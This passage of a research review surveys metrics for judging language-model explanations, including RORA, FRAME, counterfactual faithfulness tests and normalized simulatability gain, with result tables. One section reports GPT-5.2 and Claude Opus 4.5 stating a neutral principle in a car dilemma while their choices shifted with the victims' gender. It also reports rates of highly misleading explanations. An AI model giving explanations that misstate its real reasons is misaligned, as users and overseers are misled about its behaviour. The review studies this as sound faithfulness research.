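Jiang and colleagues designed RORA, short for "robust free-text rationale evaluation", to start from the question instead. If $R_L$ is the part of the explanation that leaks the label, they want to estimate

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \setminus R_L \to Y \mid X),$$

which is the usable information in the rest of the explanation, given the question $X$. Since they can't cleanly cut the leak out of a sentence, they train an evaluator to ignore it.

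Jiang and colleagues start by finding the words that leak the label. They train a small classifier, FastText, to predict the label from the explanation alone. They then use integrated gradients, a method that assigns each word a share of the prediction, and average each word's share over the dataset. Words above a threshold count as leaking. They use a weak model on the theory that it can't follow reasoning and must rely on shortcuts. In "The answer is True", this procedure should flag "True".

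Next, they train T5 to fill gaps in an explanation when given the question and a label. They then remove the flagged words and have T5 fill those gaps once for each possible label. For an item whose gold label is "True", T5 should produce "The answer is False" when given "False". If a flagged word has little to do with the label, T5 will usually put the same word back, because it can infer the word from the question and the rest of the explanation. The result is one copy of the dataset for each label, with the same questions and gold labels but different leaks.

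Finally, they train an evaluator on all the copies with invariant risk minimization, a technique for making a model rely only on patterns that hold in every copy. The loss for an evaluator $\Phi$ is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Phi) = \sum_{e} \left( \mathcal{L}^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w \mid w = 1}\, \mathcal{L}^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}^e$ is the ordinary prediction loss on copy $e$. The multiplier $w$ scales the evaluator's output, so the gradient measures whether making the evaluator more or less confident would reduce its loss on that copy. An evaluator that relied on the word "True" would often be confidently wrong, so lowering its confidence would reduce its loss. The penalty is zero only if no such adjustment would help on any copy. Jiang and colleagues reason that, because the labels are the same across copies, an evaluator that is optimal on every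 copy cannot depend on whatever differs between them.

The RORA score compares this evaluator with a model $\Theta$ that sees only the question, using the original, unedited explanations:

$$\text{RORA} = \mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\Phi(y \mid x, r) - \log p_\Theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

Masking the flagged words would be easier, but the label can still leak because a model can infer a masked word from the words around it. For example, English negation attaches to an auxiliary verb, so a model can often tell from the form of the main verb that the masked word before it was "didn't". Jiang and colleagues found in pilot experiments that models exploited such clues.

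### Four explanations for the same answer

The RORA paper tests its metric on StrategyQA with four kinds of explanation. For the Chuck Norris question, they are the dataset's facts about people and horses, the same facts followed by "The answer is True", the vacuous "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", and "The answer is True" alone. A good metric should give the facts similar scores with and without the leaked answer, and give the other two explanations much lower scores.

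Scores can be compared only within a row. RORA normally uses T5 as the evaluator, but Jiang and colleagues also tried DeBERTa, another pretrained language model.

| Metric | Facts | Facts and leak | Vacuous | Leak only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA with T5 | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA with DeBERTa | 0.381 | 0.348 | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| $\mathcal{V}$-information without RORA's three steps | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
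| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| RQ | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA's scores separate information from leakage. RQ scores "The answer is True" almost three times as high as the facts. LAS is undefined for both kinds of explanation that contain this sentence, because all of them leak. REV scores the vacuous explanation as intended but gives its highest score to the plain leak.

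Switching from accuracy to probabilities doesn't solve the problem by itself. Without RORA's three steps, the leak scores 0.673, close to the 0.693 that a perfect explanation would score if the evaluator were at 50–50 after seeing only the question. The three steps reduce the leak's score to 0.038.

RORA doesn't remove the leakage completely. With T5 as the evaluator, the vacuous explanation still scores more than a third as high as the facts. With DeBERTa, it scores about 7% as high, and the facts score more than three times as high as they do with T5. Such differences are expected from a measure of usable information, but they mean that a RORA score depends on the evaluator as well as the explanation.

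Jiang and colleagues repeated the test on CommonsenseQA, where every question has its own answer choices. They used ECQA's human explanations as the standard and also scored those from CoS-E 1.11. The small model used to detect leaks here was an LSTM, an older type of neural network.

| Metric | ECQA | ECQA and leak | Vacuous | Leak only | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 1.30 | 1.33 | 0.325 | 0.025 | 0.398 |
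| REV | 0.284 | 0.271 | 0.013 | −0.010 | 0.128 |
| LAS | 0.365 | 0.373 | 0.425 | 0.506 | 0.198 |
| RQ | 0.425 | 0.432 | 0.402 | 0.432 | 0.235 |

RORA again ranks the explanations sensibly. CoS-E scores only slightly above the vacuous sentences, which fits Sun and colleagues' finding that most of its explanations add no background knowledge. REV also ranks them sensibly here, but Jiang and colleagues attribute this to its evaluator not being given the question, so a leaked answer alone isn't enough to determine the label.

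### Agreement with people

Jiang and colleagues also had four language models write explanations for 229 StrategyQA items. Three crowdworkers judged whether each explanation supported the answer and, if so, how much it added beyond restating the question and answer. Ratings ran from −1 to 3.

| Writer | Human rating | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 0.283 | −0.066 | 0.161 | 0.316 |
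| GPT-3.5 | 2.32 | 0.253 | −0.083 | 0.215 | 0.311 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.16 | 0.100 | −0.035 | 0.084 | 0.121 |
| Flan-T5 Large | 0.39 | 0.061 | −0.013 | 0.027 | 0.071 |

RORA ranks the four writers in the same order as people did, but so does RQ, even though it fails on leaks. Ranking four writers is therefore too easy a test to show that adjusting for leaks improves agreement with people. A harder test is the correlation with people's judgments across individual explanations, which was 0.36 for RORA and 0.05 for REV. A correlation of 0.36 is useful for comparing large sets of explanations but too weak for judging a single one.

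The instructions also told crowdworkers to ignore whether the answer was true in the real world, so neither their ratings nor RORA would penalize an explanation for supporting its answer with a false statement.

### What RORA can miss

RORA treats a word as a leak if it helps a small model predict the label. This test can miss leaks that a small model can't use, and it can flag genuine reasons that are easy to use. If a film review is negative because "the acting was terrible", the word "terrible" is both the reason and the easiest clue to the label, and RORA would probably edit it out.

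Other leaks may be too subtle for the small model. One ECQA question asks which town is known for disco. The human explanation for "Rio de Janeiro" also rejects other choices, with statements such as "Hotel is not the town known for disco." If a small model can't work out the answer by elimination, a stronger evaluator might get credit for information that came from the leak. Jiang and colleagues' constructed leaks don't include any that work by elimination.

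Invariant training can fail too. Jiang and colleagues describe a case where one copy of the data contains the leak and the other masks it. An evaluator can use the leak when it is visible and reason from the facts when it isn't. This strategy is the best one on both copies, so it incurs no penalty, even though the evaluator still depends on the leak. RORA avoids this case by replacing the leak with a misleading one, which works only if the small model has found the leak. Jiang and colleagues also cite a study by Dranker and colleagues, in which invariant training showed potential advantages over ordinary training when shortcuts were strong and common and there was plenty of data.

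The weight $\lambda$ also matters. Jiang and colleagues tried values from 1 to 1,000 with DeBERTa. The scores for the facts with and without the leak converged as $\lambda$ rose to 20, but above 100 the evaluator began to ignore useful content too, and all the scores fell towards zero. They used $\lambda = 10$. They could see which settings worked because they had made the leaks themselves. Someone applying RORA to a new dataset would need to construct similar examples to check the settings.

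### Measuring leaks in longer reasoning

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) applies some of the same ideas to chains of thought. It scores a chain $Z$ by how much it reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, $H(Y \mid X) - H(Y \mid X, Z)$, and tracks the reduction after each step. RORA's designers rejected this kind of quantity in its unadjusted form. The score has no term for leakage, so a final step that states the answer can raise it. The estimate also averages the model's uncertainty at each word of the correct answer, which can be low even when the model favors a wrong word.

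*Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a study of how one model's reasoning helps another, instead finds the point at which a chain of thought first states the full correct answer. For AIME, a mathematics competition with integer answers, it searches the text for the number. For two other benchmarks, it uses a DeepSeek model to find the statement, with instructions not to solve the problem or combine clues from separate steps. Researchers can then study the text before that point separately. But this definition of leakage covers only explicit statements of the answer, so a derivation that stops one obvious step short would count as non-leaking.

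Language models can also judge what an explanation adds. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), GPT-4o lists the information in an explanation that isn't equivalent to the hypothesis it supports, and the explanation counts as informative if the list isn't empty. This test rejects vacuous explanations, but an explanation can pass by adding one irrelevant detail, so relevance and truth need separate checks.

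Asking a model for a more general verdict can be uninformative. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025) presented GPT-4o with 360 questions, along with their answers and generated explanations, and asked whether each explanation helped reach the answer. GPT-4o rejected one, and a human check found that rejection mistaken. The explanations may all have been good, but a judge that already has the answer will have difficulty noticing when an explanation merely gives it away.

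### Three requirements for a metric

*FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) proposes three axioms for testing metrics that measure how well an explanation matches a model's output. First, the predicted label itself, used as the explanation, should get the highest score, because nothing matches the output better. Second, rewording this ideal explanation should barely change its score, while changing its meaning should change the score a lot. Third, the ideal explanation's score shouldn't depend on how accurate the task model is.

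They tested four metrics, each of which subtracts accuracy without an explanation from accuracy with one. The table gives results for CoS-E 1.0 in percentage points.

| Simulator | Score of the predicted label (higher is better) | Change when its meaning changes (higher is better) | Gap between the model's right and wrong answers (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task model itself | −34.39 | 26.91 | 23.41 |
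| Pretrained T5, gold labels (as in RQ) | 17.93 | 83.09 | 27.56 |
| Pretrained T5, predicted labels (similar to LAS) | 18.60 | 15.09 | 23.20 |
| T5 without pretraining, predicted labels | 23.83 | 26.21 | 5.37 |

Using the task model as its own simulator fails the first axiom. The model already predicts its own outputs perfectly from the input, so adding an explanation can only make its predictions worse. The RQ-style metric responds best to changes in meaning but fails the third axiom. On e-SNLI it also fails the first, with a score of −1.70 for the predicted label. The LAS-style metric, which omits the leakage groups, does poorly on the second and third axioms.

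Chan and colleagues blame pretraining, which gives the simulator its own knowledge and makes it hard to isolate what the explanation contributes. They propose the metric in the last row, whose simulators start from random weights. This metric does best overall on the first and third axioms. They call its results on the second axiom competitive, which seems generous for CoS-E, where the RQ-style metric was about three times as sensitive to changes in meaning.

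Part of the improvement comes from a simulator without pretraining having more room to gain. On e-SNLI, seeing the predicted label adds 54.77 points for that simulator but only 9.10 for a pretrained one, which can already guess most outputs. Chan and colleagues imitated the lack of pretraining in people by shifting every letter of the text one place along the alphabet, so that "hello" became "ifmmp" and readers could no longer use what they knew about language. Five annotators gained 71.6 points from seeing the predicted label with the shifted text, compared with 51.6 with ordinary text.

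FRAME's first axiom conflicts with RORA because "The answer is True" is nearly identical to FRAME's ideal explanation, while RORA is designed to give it no credit. They are compatible only if FRAME measures how well an explanation matches an output and RORA measures how much it contributes beyond naming the output. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their ideal explanation reveals very little about a model's reasoning, and they recommend that researchers move beyond this kind of metric.

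RORA doesn't measure faithfulness either. In the StrategyQA test, the language models were given the answers and wrote explanations for them, so they had no decision of their own to describe. A model that chose its answer by a shortcut could still score well by listing relevant facts it hadn't used.

### Testing an explanation's logic on the model itself

The remaining metric, Faithfulness-through-Counterfactuals (FTC), tests the task model directly and needs no evaluator trained on explanations. Sia and colleagues apply it to natural language inference. They use the explanation to rewrite the hypothesis, work out which label should follow if the explanation is right, and check whether the task model predicts that label.

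In an invented example, the premise describes a man asleep and the hypothesis is "The man is running". The model predicts contradiction and explains that sleeping is not running. Replacing "running" with "sleeping" gives the counterfactual hypothesis "The man is sleeping". If the explanation gives the model's actual reason, the prediction should change to entailment. If the model still predicts contradiction, its behaviour conflicts with its explanation.

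The expected label depends on the original one. When the explanation for an entailment says that A is the same as B, swapping them should leave the label unchanged. When the explanation for a neutral label says that A does not imply B, a hypothesis with A should be entailed and one with B should remain neutral. With $p(y^{\text{cf}})$ for the expected label and $p(\hat{y}^{\text{cf}})$ for the model's prediction, the score is

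$$\text{FTC} = 1 - d\left(p(\hat{y}^{\text{cf}}),\, p(y^{\text{cf}})\right),$$

where $d$ is a measure of distance. In the simplest version, the score is 1 if the prediction matches the expected label and 0 if it doesn't.

Leaking the label doesn't raise an explanation's FTC score, because the task model never reads the explanation. For example, "You can not infer they are at church" reveals the neutral label but contains no pair of terms to swap. Sia and colleagues tested FTC on the two sets of explanations that LAS had ranked in the wrong order. In the version of FTC that compares probabilities, explanations based on the image, hypothesis and label scored 0.126, while explanations based on the label alone scored −0.245.

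Rewriting the hypothesis is difficult to automate. If the hypothesis is that a boy is outside, and the explanation is that tire swings are usually outdoors, a naive swap can produce "the boy is a tire swing". Sia and colleagues used GPT-Neo, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, first to extract the two terms and then to rewrite the sentence. The method also assumes that the explanation gives a sufficient reason. If a hypothesis contradicts the premise in two ways and the explanation covers only one, the model should still predict contradiction after the swap, so a true but incomplete explanation will fail.

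To validate FTC, Sia and colleagues collected human labels for counterfactual hypotheses written by people and checked whether FTC was higher when the task model agreed with those labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no separation between agreement and disagreement, the probability version of FTC scored between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of item, and LAS scored between 0.41 and 0.59. They expected FTC to do well because this test resembles the way they calculate it. They had also excluded items for which most annotators chose a different label from the one the logic required. With those items included, they report negative results, which they attribute to poor human explanations.

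## Can explanations be tested on inputs other than the one they explain?

FTC rewrites the input and checks the task model's prediction on the new version. In a more general test, an observer reads an explanation and predicts the model's answer to a different question. This blocks simple label leakage, because restating the answer to one question doesn't reveal the answer to another.

In one example from *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered "yes" and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork, and that a BLT contains bacon. An observer then has to predict GPT-4's answer to a counterfactual question, a changed version of the first: "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" The same reason applies to pork belly, so the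 observer should infer "yes", but GPT-4 answered "no". The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but misleading about how GPT-4 would answer the second question.

If GPT-4 had written only "The answer is yes", the observer would have had no reason to expect any particular answer about pork belly, but could still have guessed that the model would say yes again. In a fair comparison, the observer therefore sees the first answer both with and without the explanation.

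A false explanation can pass a test on other inputs. Suppose a model predicts that eagles can fly and explains this by claiming that all birds can fly. If it also predicts that penguins can fly, the explanation describes the model correctly even though some birds can't fly.

### Removing the explanations before the test

Pruthi and colleagues let the observer study explanations during training and remove them for the test. They compare this to graduate admissions, where applicants study past applications and decisions to predict how a committee will decide on new ones. If the committee attaches informative reasons to its past decisions, applicants should get better at predicting. A reason such as "We received far too many applications" reveals that an application was rejected but doesn't help applicants predict the next decision.

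In their experiments, the committee is a teacher model and the applicant is a student model. One student trains on inputs and the teacher's outputs, while another also gets the teacher's explanations. With $f_T(x)$ for the teacher's output and $f_S(x)$ for the student's, a student's simulation accuracy is

$$A(f_S, f_T) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\mathbb{1}\{f_S(x) = f_T(x)\}\right].$$

The explanations are worth the difference in accuracy between the two students.

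The main teacher was a BERT classifier that judged film reviews, and each explanation highlighted 10% of the words in a review. Each student learned either to concentrate its attention on the highlighted words or to reproduce the highlights as a second task.

Pruthi and colleagues included a trivial explanation that highlighted the first tenth of the words in positive reviews and the next tenth in negative ones. An observer who could see these highlights at test time would predict every output correctly. A BERT student trained on 1,000 reviews without explanations matched the teacher on 91.5% of new reviews. The figure was 82.8% when the student was trained with the trivial explanation and 93.9% when it was trained with highlights based on the teacher's attention weights. The trivial explanation probably did harm by directing the student's attention to the opening of every review.

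One result is an exception to Pruthi and colleagues' conclusion that trivial explanations don't outperform having none. A student built on a BiLSTM, an older type of network, was trained on 4,000 reviews and learned the highlights as a second task. Its accuracy was 71.1% without explanations, 75.8% with random highlights and 77.4% with the code. With the genuine methods it scored between 74.8% and 79.5%, so much of the gain seems to have come from having any second task at all. With 8,000 reviews, the code's advantage over no explanation shrank to 0.6 points.

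An explanation can also score well on this test because it helps the student learn the task. The teacher classified 93.5% of reviews correctly, so highlighting words that express an opinion could help a student match it even if the teacher had relied on other words. In a separate experiment, human highlights raised the accuracy of a student trained on 600 human-labeled reviews from 75.5% to 81.5%.

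The researchers also tried the test on 30 crowdworkers. Each saw 40 reviews with explanations, then predicted the model's output for 20 reviews without explanations. Accuracy was 68% for workers shown LIME highlights, 69% for those shown attention-based highlights and 75% for those shown random ones. None of the differences was statistically significant. This design mostly uses models as students because training a person on thousands of examples is impractical.

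### Precision and generality

In Chen and colleagues' design, the observer keeps the explanation during the test. Let $e$ be the explanation of the original input and $x'$ a new input. The observer infers an answer $h_e(x')$ or decides that the explanation doesn't imply one, in which case the researchers discard the question. Let $C^*$ be the set of remaining questions and $o_{x'}$ the model's actual answer. Precision is the share of these questions for which the observer's inference is correct:

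$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C^*|} \sum_{x' \in C^*} \mathbb{1}[h_e(x') = o_{x'}].$$

Suppose researchers write ten questions, the explanation implies an answer to six of them, and the model gives the implied answer on five of those six. Precision is then 5/6, or about 83%.

Generality measures how varied those questions are. With $\alpha$ for a measure of similarity between two questions, it is

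$$\text{generality} = 1 - \frac{1}{|C^*|(|C^*|-1)} \sum_{x' \neq x''} \alpha(x', x'').$$

"Humans do not consume meat" implies answers to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not consume pork", so it is more general.

Observers may use their own general knowledge to fill gaps in an explanation. From "Omnivores can use chopsticks", they should infer that the model will answer that pigs can use chopsticks, because pigs are omnivores. If the model wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores, it may answer "no" while still following the stated rule, and its explanation will lose precision.

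Chen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on StrategyQA and on choosing which of two responses people preferred. The models wrote explanations either before answering, as a chain of thought, or afterwards. People made the inferences for StrategyQA, and GPT-4 made them for the preference task. The table gives precision in per cent.

| Task | GPT-3.5, before | GPT-3.5, after | GPT-4, before | GPT-4, after |
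|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 77.3 | 76.8 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| Preferred response | 86.3 | 85.2 | 93.0 | 91.5 |

Both tasks have two possible answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Explaining before answering made no consistent difference, even though an explanation can influence the answer only if it is written first. As a check, the researchers had a model explain the answer it had not chosen, and precision on StrategyQA fell from 83.4% to 38.2%.

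People also rated how plausible the explanations were. Across the four explanations of each question, the average correlation between plausibility and precision was 0.012. Raters' plausibility scores correlated with each other at 0.388, so disagreement among raters can't fully explain the low correlation. Each explanation's precision was calculated from at most ten questions, which adds noise and could hide a modest relationship. Even so, picking the most convincing explanation would have helped a reader little or not at all in predicting these models. Generality was also nearly uncorrelated with precision, with correlations between −0.007 and 0.048.

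Precision, like the raw accuracy that LAS adjusts, is not compared with a baseline. An observer who saw no explanation and assumed that the model would repeat its first answer might also be right most of the time.

### Measuring the gain on newer models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, add that baseline. A predictor model sees the original question, the tested model's answer and a counterfactual question, and predicts the tested model's new answer. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. Their score, normalized simulatability gain (NSG), is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

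$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 9 of a possible 30 points, so NSG is 30%. A negative score means explanations made predictions worse. NSG is unstable when the baseline is close to 100%, because the possible gain it divides by is then small.

Part of the motivation for NSG is that tests with misleading cues detect unfaithfulness only when a model falls for the cue, so they become less able to detect it as models learn to resist such cues. NSG doesn't require the model to make a mistake.

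The study took its questions from seven datasets of structured records, covering heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas. Each counterfactual is another case that differs from the original in at most two features, such as a patient's age and type of chest pain. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs. It averaged the predictions of five models, some of which were among the 18.

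Every model's explanations helped on average. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, corresponding to accuracy gains of 3.8 to 10.8 points. Scores rose with size among the Qwen 3 models, from 0.6 billion parameters upwards, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

NSG differed greatly between tasks. It was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset it was indistinguishable from zero or worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. The rate of such explanations was 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model.

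In one case, GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same dilemma. Anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the car would continue straight again, and wouldn't have suspected that gender mattered.

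Protected characteristics did not generally show this pattern. In the income task, changes to a person's education or occupation made misleading explanations more likely, but changes to sex, race or age did not. Mayne and colleagues think most failures happened because complicated judgements are hard to describe, and they saw little sign that models were hiding social bias.

Some failures come from randomness in the tested model's answers, which no explanation could predict. The researchers estimated the effect of this randomness by sampling many answers from two models. A predictor that always knew the most common answer would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen3-32B, whose explanations achieved 35.6%. For Gemma 3 27B, the figures were 91.0% and 34.9%. Randomness therefore accounts for less than half of each model's shortfall from 100%.

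### The choice of new questions

A counterfactual question can fail to test whether an explanation is faithful if the answer depends on something the explanation leaves out. Mayne and colleagues repeat an example in which a model says that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs 2 grams and the pea weighs 1 gram. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the observer also needs to know what the model believes a dollar bill weighs, so even an entirely faithful explanation may not help.

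*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) holds the explanations fixed and compares seven sets of follow-up questions based on StrategyQA. Three language models wrote one set each. The other four sets used controlled edits inspired by pragmatics, the study of how context affects meaning. One edit replaces a term, so that "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" becomes a question about a sports car. Another changes a quantity, such as from "all birds" to "some birds". The remaining edits add relevant facts to the question or change one of its assumptions, such as that France has a king.

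Two language models, a weaker judge and a stronger one, predicted the answers of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3. Chains of thought raised the weaker judge's accuracy by an average of 30.2 points and the stronger judge's by 14.9. Explanations written after the answer raised accuracy by 31.5 and 15.6 points, respectively. The stronger judge gained less because it could already predict more answers without help.

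These gains may overstate how much better the judges' guesses became, because a judge could decline to predict if it decided the available information was insufficient. On questions with added facts, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time without an explanation, which is worse than random guessing. It had presumably declined to answer many of them, so part of its improvement may have come from guessing more often.

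Hong and Roth also tested 28 people on GPT-4's explanations. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, about 15 answers out of 700, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The language-model judge agreed with people's yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time, so its larger gains are weak evidence that explanations help people.

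Whether people's accuracy rose or fell with an explanation depended on the choice of questions. On questions with added facts, it rose from 76% to 82%. On questions written by GPT-3.5, it fell by 2 points. On questions with changed assumptions, people were right only 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one. Some participants wrote that the explanation didn't address the condition that had changed.

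Other explanations drew attention to a detail that didn't matter. One participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of an explanation that turned a correct prediction into an incorrect one.

Explanations were more useful for countering the tendency to assume that a model will repeat its first answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, its explanations reduced how often the judges repeated that answer by 20 to 30 points on the questions written by language models, but by close to zero with changed assumptions.

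### Explanations that supply missing evidence

An explanation that can't reveal the next answer by restating the last one may still contain evidence that answers the next question. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) illustrates this problem. It compares explanations that models write themselves with sentences based on feature attribution. Attribution methods estimate which parts of the input mattered by changing them and measuring how the output responds.

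The researchers used SQuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, including some questions that the passages don't answer. They paired each of 1,204 questions with another question about the same passage and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to the second question. The table shows the gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points, from giving GPT-5-mini an explanation.

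| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its most influential word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Reasons the model wrote after answering | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word only | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

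For Llama 3, a randomly chosen sentence from the passage produced a gain of about 4.5 points, so the attribution method selected more useful sentences than chance. But the judge was also sensitive to presentation. Naming the most influential word after quoting the same sentence added information but almost halved the gain. With DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the gain from the most influential sentence fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points. Chains of thought still helped most, with a gain of 17.9 points.

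Hong and Roth say the judge sees the full original input, but the prompts they print contain the two questions and the model's first answer, without the passage. If those were the complete prompts, an explanation that quoted or described the passage gave the judge information that the tested model already had. In one example, the follow-up question asks when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted 1890. The chain of thought pointed out that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, and the judge then correctly predicted that the model would call the question unanswerable. The judge may have needed only that fact about the passage to make the correct prediction.

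This could also explain why whole sentences helped more than single words. The student-teacher test avoids the problem because students see the passage and the new question but no explanation at test time. Hong and Roth ran a version of this test. Compared with training on answers alone, training on chains of thought brought a small student 15.3 points closer to Llama 3 and 3.3 points closer to Mistral. Training on the most influential sentences changed the results by −1.0 and 0 points, although those sentences had helped the judge considerably.

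### Simulators that solve the task themselves

An observer can also make correct predictions while ignoring the explanations. Poché and colleagues suspect that language models usually classify the new input themselves and adjust only slightly for what they have read about the classifier. That would explain how their simulators scored above 70% without examples or explanations.

In one task, a classifier assigns biographies to occupations. One explanation method associated dentists with "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as concepts that counted against being a dentist. Despite this difference, both methods averaged 0.712 on questions about dentists, physicians and surgeons. On film reviews, the simulators almost always chose the gold label regardless of what the prompt contained, even though half of the classifier's outputs were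 wrong.

Explanations made the clearest difference on a dataset of emotions with overlapping labels, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator can't easily solve the task alone. Telling simulators to imitate the classifier didn't solve the problem and generally lowered their scores. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't prove the simulators didn't use the explanations, since the explanations may have contained little useful information.

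Hiding the class names blocks this shortcut but creates another. One baseline, which Poché and colleagues call classes-as-concepts, only matches codes to class names, such as "Class_0" to "surgeon". A simulator can then classify a new biography on its own and translate its answer into the code. This baseline beat every real concept-based method. Testing on a new input therefore doesn't prevent leakage when the explanation reveals a code that applies to every input. Removing the class names from explanations wouldn't be enough, because synonyms can reveal the same code.

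Poché and colleagues recommend including a baseline of this kind and oversampling the classifier's errors, so that solving the task correctly isn't enough for a high score. They advise researchers to choose new or difficult tasks, use several simulators, favour the more capable ones, and report each simulator's results separately. They also ask for enough repeated runs to give stable estimates, effect sizes, and tests of statistical significance.

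NSG's baseline removes the credit for solving the task, but a small gain could still mean either that the explanation was uninformative or that the simulator didn't use it.

### Predicting behaviour without describing its cause

Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Access to a hidden reasoning trace can't be the only source of the advantage, because it also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which don't produce one.

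In every model family, replacement explanations from other families retained about nine-tenths of the NSG score. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with the replacements. The models that wrote the replacements had no access to the tested model's computation, so most of the predictive value must come from something else, such as reasons that many capable models would find relevant to the same case. Hong and Roth's Wikipedia experiment had a similar result. Llama 3's own chains of thought improved predictions of its answers by 24.0 points, and Qwen's improved predictions of the same answers by 22.8.

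An explanation can also predict a model's outputs on other inputs because the reason it gives often occurs with the real one. Suppose that a model diagnoses heart disease mainly from age but cites cholesterol. If the test patients are older and also have higher cholesterol, an observer who believes the explanation will correctly predict the model's diagnoses. Changing only a patient's age would expose the error, because the diagnosis could change even though cholesterol stayed the same.

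Mayne and colleagues criticise tests that change just one feature, because a model's decision may depend on how several features interact. They also object to artificial edits that can produce medically inconsistent patients. They use real records instead, which avoids both problems but can preserve the correlations that make a false reason look predictive. Some of their pairs differ in a single feature, but the overall score averages these with the rest. That average is useful to a doctor who wants to anticipate the model's diagnoses of similar patients, but a doctor who suspects that the model is judging patients by age needs to see the results for pairs in which only age differs.

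## Do models learn from what explanations say?

Training on explanations could make a model more accurate in several ways. Most obviously, the model could learn from their content. The sentence about hamburgers and good times, for instance, contains a fact that could help with other questions. The explanations could instead give away the label, or give the model more text to write and so more computation before it answers. Researchers can test these possibilities by changing the explanations while keeping the questions and gold labels the same.

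| If accuracy rises because… | …the model should do as well with |
|---|---|
| the explanation reveals the label | the label alone, as in "The answer is True" |
| writing more text allows more computation | meaningless filler of the same length |
| words related to the question are useful in themselves | the same words in random order |
| the model benefits from a familiar format | a well-formed explanation of a different problem |
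| the content teaches the model something about the problem | none of these substitutes |

Each comparison also needs a model trained without explanations. Otherwise, a high score with nonsense explanations may only mean that the questions were easy.

### Learning to read off the label

Leaked labels also cause errors once a model is in use, because a classifier trained on leaking human explanations learns to rely on them. In use, it receives explanations that another model wrote, and some of these support wrong answers. Given an explanation that hamburgers cause indigestion, the classifier may answer "indigestion", even though it would have picked "have fun" from the question alone.

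Wiegreffe and colleagues measured rationale quality (RQ), which is how much an explanation adds to accuracy on gold labels, and their results fit this account. They trained the scoring model only on human explanations, then gave it explanations from three sources. The table shows RQ in percentage points.

| Dataset | Human explanations | Self-rationalizing T5 | T5 in reasoning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
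| e-SNLI | 7.77 | −0.86 | −1.63 |
| CoS-E 1.0 | 21.26 | −6.21 | −12.11 |
| CoS-E 1.11 | 19.09 | −6.06 | −12.77 |

On CoS-E 1.0, a T5 model given only the question was right 69.16% of the time. The scoring model was right 62.95% of the time with explanations from the self-rationalizing model and 57.05% with those from the reasoning-mode model, so it would have been more accurate with the question alone.

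The 62.95% is close to the self-rationalizing model's own accuracy on these questions, 64.84%. The corresponding figures are 55.69% and 55.61% on CoS-E 1.11, and 90.09% and 90.81% on e-SNLI. One would expect this if the scoring model usually adopted whichever label the explanation supported, although similar averages don't prove that the two models made the same mistakes.

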